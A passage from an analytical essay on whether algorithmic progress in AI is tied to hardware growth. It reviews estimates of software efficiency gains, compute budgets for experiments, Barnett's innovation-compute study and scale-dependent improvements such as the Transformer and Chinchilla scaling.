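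The least-compute method gives much higher estimates for recent models. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into capability levels and fitted a line to the most efficient models at each level. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. One critic suspected that the result came from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose makers had supposedly used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, the same pattern that worried Whitfill. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the point.

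The critic also complained that the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method isn't reliable. This was harder to answer. Scher's figures also measure how fast others catch up with an existing capability, and latecomers can train on the outputs of earlier models, so progress at the frontier may be slower. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of the rate of catching up.

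Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on training compute. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. Competition between hosts keeps profit margins on these models thin, so the remaining decline, about threefold a year, should mostly reflect software progress. This estimate covers a short period in 2024 and 2025 and the price of running models, not training them, but differences in how much compute labs use for training can't bias it in the way Whitfill describes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), provides another check. It reports that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

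Two attempts to combine the evidence gave different results. GovAI pooled four estimates, including those from prices, image recognition and the 2024 language-model study, and got about 2.5-fold a year. Ho's best guess, in an essay for Epoch AI, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Most of the other estimates capture these stages poorly.

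| Source | What it covers | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models, 2024–2025 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
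| Ho and colleagues | Most capable language models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around Scher's own guess of 20 |
| GovAI | Four pooled estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho's essay | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are personal judgments. A later recalculation of the 2024 language-model estimate with updated data widened its interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

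Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could account for his estimate of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold efficiency gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain, as do a few methods that help more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain at small scale. Companies also tune their models to popular tests, which makes measured progress look faster than progress in everyday use.

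An estimate of about threefold a year therefore has the broadest support, since it roughly agrees with the price data, the GPT-2 comparison and the older fits. Tenfold is plausible for recent years if post-training counts, but it relies more on judgment. Better data may not settle the matter soon, because estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. The gap matters for forecasts because, in GovAI's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs.

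### Three measures of hardware

At the rate Hanson described, computation per dollar doubles every two years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. AI chips have improved at a similar rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the price performance of the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years. Chips that handle numbers with fewer digits gave up to another tenfold improvement, so the rate also depends on which kind of arithmetic is measured. Epoch AI's recent figure for all AI chips sold is slightly higher, at 49% a year.

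A second measure is the total computing capacity of all existing AI chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing power of new chips sold grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year too.

Computation used in the largest training runs has grown fastest, at about four- to fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about fourfold a year over the past decade. Again, most of the growth came from spending, which rose about 2.5-fold a year, while computation per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year.

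The next table gives software doublings per hardware doubling, as in the comparison for chess and optimization. For training runs, it uses 4.5-fold, the middle of the range.

| Hardware measure | Growth per year | If software gains 3-fold a year | If software gains 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | 0.9 | 1.9 |
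| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Software progress is well outside Hanson's factor of two when compared with growth in computation per dollar. If chips doubled in performance per dollar only every two years, the ratios in the first row would be 3.2 and 6.6. Software would have to improve less than about 2.2-fold a year to come within a factor of two of the faster chip estimate. That is possible, given the width of the ranges and Whitfill's objection, but most of the central estimates are higher. The older AlexNet result was within the factor of two, with software doubling every 16 months and chips every two years, a ratio of 1.5. However, AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, and easy targets make software progress look slow.

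Both estimates of software progress are within a factor of two of the growth in total capacity or training compute. Other evidence also suggests that compute and software contribute similar amounts. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and software alone would have supplied about 0.3 units of that. GovAI uses a study in which algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and compute accounts for the rest. Grace similarly found that hardware supplied about half the progress in chess.

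### What happens to Hanson's coincidence

In machine learning, chips have kept improving at about the rate Hanson described, but software has probably improved two or more times as fast, so the match between the two rates that puzzled him mostly disappears. Better chips could still help software improve, but equal rates can no longer be cited as evidence that they do.

The match is now between software progress and growth in the amount of compute that AI companies use. Most of that growth comes from spending, so money is an obvious candidate for the common cause Hanson was looking for. The companies that bought more chips also hired more researchers. GovAI cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT. Such hiring could have the same effect as the steady supply of graduate students that one of Hanson's readers pointed to, but much faster.

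It's also possible that the extra compute itself produces the software progress, whoever pays for it. The matching rates don't show whether this or a common cause is responsible. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because the estimated contributions of compute and software are not independent. Training compute and software quality have risen together, and Ho and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell which one led to an improvement. If a fit attributes too much of the improvement to compute, it will attribute too little to software.

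Periods when training compute and capability don't grow together are more informative. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was probably the reason. Software can therefore advance for a while without larger training runs. But the total stock of AI chips was still growing about threefold a year, and companies could use the new chips for research as well as training.

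## More computing power lets researchers test more ideas

Hanson's first explanation for the link between hardware and algorithms was that people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try most of them. In 2013 he had little more than hearsay to support this. Several AI developers have since published budgets or complete logs of their experiments, which show how much computing power it takes to try an idea and how much of their total goes to such experiments.

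### From an idea to the final run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters. The company trained it on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The team started from a design that already worked. Someone would then propose a change, such as a new source of text, which cost no compute. The first trial was an *ablation*, a training run that differs from the standard one in a single respect. SmolLM3's developers usually ran these on a smaller model, with one billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Each took about a day and a half on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.)

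A promising change then needs tuning, because the best settings for the old method may not suit the new one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. One common setting worked best at about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and at about 0.1 for AdamW, the usual choice. A fair comparison therefore takes many runs for each method. Without them, researchers may credit a new method with gains they could have had by tuning the old one. Wen and colleagues made the training of a small model up to twice as fast by tuning just one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe. Inventors of new optimizers had typically claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

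The next trial is closer to the final run. For SmolLM3, the team trained the full three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at the speed of the final run. Even that takes too much computing power for the largest models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time, so its developers ran some tests on a model with three billion parameters that used half a billion at a time. Companies may also do large trial runs before a very large run. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI staff discussion about training that model, quotes one staff member recalling "a number of very large de-risking runs".

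If a change still helps, the team adds it to the standard design and tests the next change against the new version. Two changes that help separately may not help together, because the parts of a model affect one another, but no team has enough computing power to test every combination.

| Step in building SmolLM3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One test on the small model | about 300 |
| One test on the full-size model | about 2,500 |
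| All tests (more than 100) | 115,200 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Final run | 276,480 |

A shortage of chips delays every step after the first. Run one at a time on eight H100s, a hundred small tests would take about five months. The team's 192 H100s for testing could have run 24 at once and finished in about a week. But some tests have to wait for the results of others, because they build on whatever the team decided to keep. Faster chips shorten each of those tests. Using more chips for a single test can also shorten it, but only up to a point.

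Hugging Face thinks the speed of this cycle is what consistently distinguishes successful teams. A team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. The company also estimates that, with enough compute, two or three people could probably *pretrain* a model like Llama 3 today. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. This suggests chips are scarcer than people for this kind of work, although such a small team would rely on years of experiments by others.

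### Why theory rarely replaces the test

So far, researchers have to train a language model to find out reliably how well it will write code after a change in its training data. The result depends on how billions of parameters adjust to trillions of tokens, and researchers can't calculate it in advance. By contrast, a mathematician can count the steps that a sorting method needs without running it.

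Informed guesses are often wrong. Hugging Face reports, for example, that training on a large archive of scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models and can make small ones worse. The papers are full of knowledge, which makes them seem like excellent training material, but their narrow academic style is unlike the varied text that models learn best from.

Small tests can also mislead. Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." SmolLM3's developers had this problem with two new optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), both beat AdamW in small tests, but training the three-billion-parameter model with them tended to diverge, or become unstable and stop making progress, so the team went back to AdamW.

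Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of four sizes, using up to eight times the standard amount of data for each size. The best rivals were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. A laboratory with only enough computing power to test the smallest models would have overestimated the gain for larger ones.

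An idea that fails at a larger size may still work after more experiments, though. SmolLM3's team had good reason to drop Muon with the time and chips it had, but others' further experiments made it work at a far larger scale. Kimi K2's developers used a modified version to train their trillion-parameter model.

Careful researchers can also reach different answers because they have different machines. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison at about the same time, found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than Mars. Wen's group thinks most of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. Semenov's group seems to have worked mainly with one to eight H100s, which suit small batches, while Wen's group had the equivalent of about twelve and used larger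 batches.

Some ideas can't be tested on small models. Ho's examples are training on human ratings of a model's answers and training a model to reason before it answers. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. People could have had these ideas years earlier, and in some cases did, but they needed a large model to test them. These examples fit Hanson's first explanation, since the trials had to wait for compute, and fit his second equally well, since the methods would have been of little use on smaller models.

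### How much compute goes to experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The total is based on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. It calculated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from estimates of the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, and used rough estimates of FLOP for the other models. These assumptions and estimates could be well off, but the final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to make up half of the total.

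Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company released. Direct measurements are available for two open projects. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, using internal logs that Kyutai provided.

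| Developer or model | Source | What the source counts | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Denain and Wu | Spending | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | Denain and Wu | Spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | Denain and Wu | Spending | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Morrison and colleagues | GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | López-Rauhut and colleagues | GPU-hours | under 4% |
| SmolLM3, without post-training | Hugging Face | GPU-hours | 63% |

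In the companies' accounts, the rest of the compute went to generating artificial training data and training models that they never released, as well as to testing ideas. Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and during debugging. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the money.

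Moshi's logs are the most detailed. Design and tuning, including work on directions the team later abandoned, took 71% of the compute. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations that checked the design choices for the published paper.

The share seems to depend on how new the work is. Developing Moshi's fairly standard language model took about 6.5 times the compute of its final training run. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, the factor was about 40. SmolLM3, at the other end of the table, followed a conventional design and built on its predecessor's recipe. Its figure also leaves out post-training, where much of the experimenting now happens. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 91% at every stage of post-training. Development took only about half of the total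 compute for an earlier group of models from the same institute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each of which has its own settings and needs its own trials.

If experiments serve mainly to find out what works, companies that can copy the leaders should need fewer of them. MiniMax fits this prediction, since it spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. Anthropic has accused it of harvesting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be one way of learning from a leader. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is larger than the other two companies' largely because of a rough estimate for one family of video models, without which it would be about 12%.

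These budgets show that companies value experiments highly. OpenAI could have put far more of its $5 billion into a larger GPT-4.5 but chose not to. But how much progress would be lost if companies halved their spending on experiments can't be inferred from the budgets, because they would presumably cut the least promising ones first. Cunningham and colleagues note that it isn't clear from outside what makes up experiment compute, and they ask AI companies to publish a breakdown.

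Most of the recent growth in these budgets has come from higher spending rather than better chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That sum also pays for serving customers. If research kept the same share, the larger budget alone would let OpenAI buy about three times as much computing power for research. A year of chip improvements would add only about 30 to 50% to the computing power each dollar buys, depending on the estimate.

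### The compute behind 36 innovations

Company budgets don't show how much compute a particular discovery needed. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that came from earlier models in the two families. These were the leading open models when they came out, and their developers had described them in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough information. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

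Past experiments often used little computing power. Those in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much arithmetic in a little over a day. A single small test for SmolLM3 takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is nearly seven times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

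Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computation per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year over the same period, so better chips account for roughly a third of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale. Researchers got the rest by using more chips or more expensive ones.

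Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. He found that about half would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that about half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

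If Barnett is right, Hanson's mechanism is weaker than the budgets suggest. But he counted only the experiments that researchers reported for ideas that succeeded. Moshi's final runs and the analyses for its paper used about 15% of the project's compute. If Barnett's counts captured the same share for each innovation, the actual amounts would be nearly seven times his estimates, or about two years of growth at the rate he found. Moshi was an unusually novel project and a whole model, so the correction for a typical innovation could be much smaller. Barnett points out that his figures are minimums for what researchers used but not for what they needed, since people with less compute would have used it more carefully.

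He also looked mainly at the first paper on each idea. Later work often has to establish that the idea holds up in bigger models, which can take much more compute than the original discovery, so this approach may miss a lot. For Muon, counting only the first small tests would leave out both SmolLM3's failed attempt to use it and the work that made a version of it suitable for Kimi K2.

Another difficulty is that the study shows whether researchers could have made a discovery, but not when. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still run a thousand failed experiments if they were willing to wait. But Hanson's question is about the rate of progress, and a three-year delay in a discovery would slow it. The count also treats all 36 innovations equally, although some saved far more compute than others.

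Other limitations could also matter. The sample excludes the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also excludes post-training, where Olmo 3's developers did proportionally more of their experimenting. Developers tend to cite their own work. For example, five of the seventeen innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. A rise in the compute that papers use may only mean that researchers use whatever chips they have.

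Barnett's conclusion is also less certain for the future. If his trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that need significant computation will typically use 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett writes that limits at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what the largest training runs used in 2025.

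The study is good evidence that a small group with modest hardware can find an important idea. It provides much less evidence about how many unsuccessful ideas the field had to try or who paid to confirm the good ones.

### Letting a program search for algorithms

Automated search runs the same cycle without needing a person to propose the next idea. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a user provides a working program and a way to score it. The system gives language models earlier versions of the program with their scores, and the models write modified versions. It then runs and scores each new version and saves the best as material for the next round. It can test versions on easy cases first and run the full test only on the promising ones, much as a human team moves from small models to large ones.

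With this method, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method required. It also made one piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut overall training time by about 1%.

With twice as many chips, a system like AlphaEvolve can write and score about twice as many candidates in a day, although the later candidates may bring smaller gains. How much this helps depends on how much compute it takes to score each one. AlphaEvolve could try thousands of versions because checking a matrix multiplication method or timing a piece of code takes little compute. If each candidate were a change to a training recipe and needed one of SmolLM3's small tests, a thousand candidates would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, more than SmolLM3's final training run.

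Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help research more where checking results takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, than in designing new architectures. Automation may even make compute scarcer, because a system that never runs out of ideas can use any number of chips to test them. Morrison and colleagues similarly warn that systems that use language models to improve training recipes could further raise the share of compute used for development.

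### Where the link weakens

More compute matters less if each test needs less of it, as happens when software becomes more efficient. But researchers haven't generally used these efficiency gains to reduce their total compute use. The compute used to develop the innovations Barnett studied kept growing while training became more efficient, perhaps because researchers wanted to know what would work in the next, larger model.

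Researchers could also run more experiments on the same chips by reducing idle time. When Olmo 3's developers trained their reasoning models by trial and error, some chips generated answers and others used those answers to update the model. The second group spent about 75% of the time waiting for the first, even after considerable engineering work, so the waste isn't easy to eliminate.

Stopping bad runs early also saves compute. Of the 3,534 training runs in Moshi's logs, 1,472 failed, but only four of the failures used more than a year of one chip's time. A small number of long runs, 13% of the total, used 89% of the compute. Further savings would therefore have to come mostly from runs that were going reasonably well, and stopping those early is risky. Wen and colleagues found that one optimizer can overtake another late in training, as the size of the adjustments shrinks.

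Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best settings on models with up to about half a billion parameters, fitted a trend, and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model without repeating the full search. Hugging Face has found that researchers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it makes a small one worse, but a change that helps the small model needs further checking. If that generally holds, teams can discard most bad ideas with little computing power and save their chips for the good ones. However, they would also discard any methods that help only at large scale.

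Sometimes data is scarcer than compute. OpenAI staff recalled that compute largely limited their research until about GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5, data limited some of it much more. One of them expected progress to come from many small gains in how much a model learns from the same text, "10% here, 20% there". Researchers need compute to test those methods too, but more chips alone would not provide the missing text.

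Finally, people can find some algorithms by reasoning alone, as in the classical problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. In machine learning, nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, and because the result is provably identical, researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it is as good. But even innovations that use few operations can require a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, one of the nine, spreads a model's training across many chips, and its developers tried it on a system with the capacity of about fifty H100s.

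## Some better algorithms pay off only at large scale

Hanson's second explanation was that some algorithms have so much overhead that they beat older methods only on problems too big for the computers of the day. People may know about such an algorithm for years and have good reason not to use it. When computers become powerful enough to handle the bigger problems, users switch, and this looks like software progress even though the algorithm was already known.

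### The crossover size

Suppose an old algorithm takes n^p steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes k × n^q steps, where q is smaller than p and k is the overhead. The new algorithm is faster only when n^(p − q) is larger than k, so the *crossover size* is k^(1/(p − q)). The overhead matters a lot when p and q are close, because the formula then raises k to a high power.

The standard method for multiplying two square matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of rows raised to the power of 3. Volker Strassen's 1969 method lowered that exponent to about 2.81. If each of the steps counted this way took twice as long in Strassen's method, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 37 rows. If each took ten times as long, the threshold would rise to about 155,000 rows.

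A result from October 2026 is a far more extreme case. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes on the order of n² steps, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results with the proof checker Lean.

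| Method | Exponent | Crossover with twofold overhead | Crossover with tenfold overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 3 to 2.81 | 37 | 155,000 |
| 3SUM, 2026 | 2 to 1.9992 | 2^1,250 | 10^1,250 |

The number 2^1,250 has 377 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Even with no overhead, the new algorithm would save only about 2% of the steps on a list of a trillion numbers. The real overhead is much more than twofold. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous" and the algorithm "potentially impractical" in its current form.

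The result matters for theory because it disproves two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. Later versions may well be faster, and the two researchers already had slightly better exponents that they left out to keep the paper simple. But no growth in hardware will make this version useful, so a practical version would require another discovery.

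### How one factoring method overtook another

Better algorithms sometimes overtake older ones as computers become more powerful. In the early 1990s the leading method for factoring large numbers was the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had invented in 1981. A newer method, the number field sieve, in theory needed less work once the numbers were large enough, but hardly anyone had used it on numbers of more than 110 digits.

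In 1993, Denny, Dodson and colleagues factored a 120-digit number with the quadratic sieve (*On the factorization of RSA-120*). This took about 825 MIPS years, where a MIPS year is a year of work by a machine that performs a million instructions per second. They estimated that the number field sieve would have needed at least 1,300. For a 129-digit number, they expected both methods to need 5,000 or more, which put the point at which the number field sieve became faster beyond 130 digits. But one of them was already improving his program for the number field sieve, and early experiments suggested that this point was closer to 125 digits.

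In the spring of 1996, the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, according to *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996).

The number field sieve could not have overtaken the quadratic sieve without growth in computing power. People could barely factor difficult 20-digit numbers in 1970, and 50-digit numbers were becoming routine in 1980. At 50 digits, the textbook running-time formulas make the number field sieve about 20 times slower than the quadratic sieve, so nobody in 1980 would have wanted it, though Denny and colleagues warn that these formulas leave out much that matters in practice. The final reversal, however, came mostly from better programs. The two methods had looked about equal at 129 digits in 1993, and one extra digit can't explain a gap of more than sixfold at 130 digits three years later. Programmers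 can therefore lower the size at which one algorithm overtakes another by reducing its overhead.

### When one scaling law is steeper than another

For neural networks, training compute plays the part of problem size. The loss, or prediction error, falls as compute rises, but never below a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Above that floor it usually follows a power law. If T is training compute, then:

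- with the old method, loss above the floor = u × T^(−a)
- with the new method, loss above the floor = v × T^(−b)

Here u and v are constants, and b is larger than a, so the new method's loss falls faster. To find the compute-equivalent gain, set the two losses equal and compare the compute each method needs:

u × T_old^(−a) = v × T_new^(−b)

T_new = constant × T_old^(a/b)

gain = T_old / T_new = constant × T_old^(1 − a/b)

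If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is twice a, the gain grows as the square root of the old method's compute, so a hundredfold increase in that compute makes the gain ten times larger. The second case is a *scale-dependent improvement*, meaning one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used.

The same gain grows faster, as T_new^(b/a − 1), when it is calculated from the new method's budget. This changes only how the gain is expressed, but it matters for reading published figures because forecasters usually start from the budgets of current models.

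### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues used this idea to explain the estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find how much individual inventions contributed, they first trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

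| Newer part | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer instead of a simpler one (SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

The gains from four changes made since 2017 overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a 3.55-fold saving in compute, but a model without any of the four needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old parts work badly in a new design, much as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Studies that remove one part at a time may therefore overstate how much each part contributes.

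The modern Transformer as a whole needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running memory of it, while a Transformer can use every earlier word directly. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further design change bring the total reduction to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

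Gundlach and colleagues next varied model size, training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted a power law to each family and found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with most of its parts in their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089, so the later inventions barely changed the exponent.

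The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much at a loss of 2.5. According to the fitted curves, getting from the first loss to the second takes about 27 times more compute for a Transformer and about 100 times more for an LSTM. The formula raises the LSTM's 100-fold increase to the power 1 − a/b, which is about 0.28. The result is 3.6, close to the 3.7-fold growth in the gap.

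If the curves continue to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gap becomes very large:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. The first version of MIT FutureTech's study, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025, put their share at 91%. The original estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the study's figure of 3,360. The difference could come from better data or from inventions the study left out, and it may be smaller if Whitfill is right that the original estimate was biased upward.

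Over the same decade, small users of compute may have gained much less from software, only about 20-fold in total at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in ten years, so at that scale software and hardware improved at similar rates, as Hanson thought, with hardware slightly ahead.

Judging by these experiments, the Transformer was useful immediately, and growth in compute then made it much more useful. The two fitted curves, extended downward, meet at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in a fraction of a second. Researchers in 2017 were already using far more compute than that, so the Transformer didn't need further hardware progress to reach its crossover.

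### An error that became expensive

The second large change did not require a new kind of network. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Later work attributed Kaplan's result to the small models his team tested, the parameters they left out of the count, and a warm-up period they kept the same length for every model.

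Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wastes, assuming that DeepMind's formula for the loss is correct. Under Kaplan's rule, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be used to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text. According to the formula, a model with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens would reach a lower loss with the same compute. Using the formula to choose the model size and amount of data would match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

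At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give almost the same result, so small experiments would hardly have revealed the problem. At 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives a saving of more than sevenfold. This gain depends on scale because the mistake grew with the compute budget; the Transformer's gain depends on scale for a different reason. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022 and then changed, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they used.

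### The same models, with 63% progress or none

Suppose a company trains the same kind of model every year with a larger budget. An LSTM would need some multiple of the company's compute to match each model, and that multiple grows every year because LSTMs fall further behind at larger scales. For a modern Transformer, the multiple may not change at all.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated efficiency growth for a series of *mixture-of-experts* models. These are Transformers divided into many sections, called experts, and each word passes through only a few of them. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary "dense" Transformers, in which every word uses the whole network.

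Both figures are correct, but only the first resembles the annual rates in the literature, which compare new models with much older ones. A forecaster who treats 63% as the rate at which researchers find new methods would expect gains to continue at that rate without more compute. In this example the gains would stop, because researchers found no new methods in any of those years.

The 63% figure also reflects higher spending more than better chips. It is calculated by assuming that compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models. If budgets had stayed flat while computation per dollar rose 1.5-fold a year, the fitted exponents imply that the advantage over LSTMs would have grown by only 15 to 20% a year.

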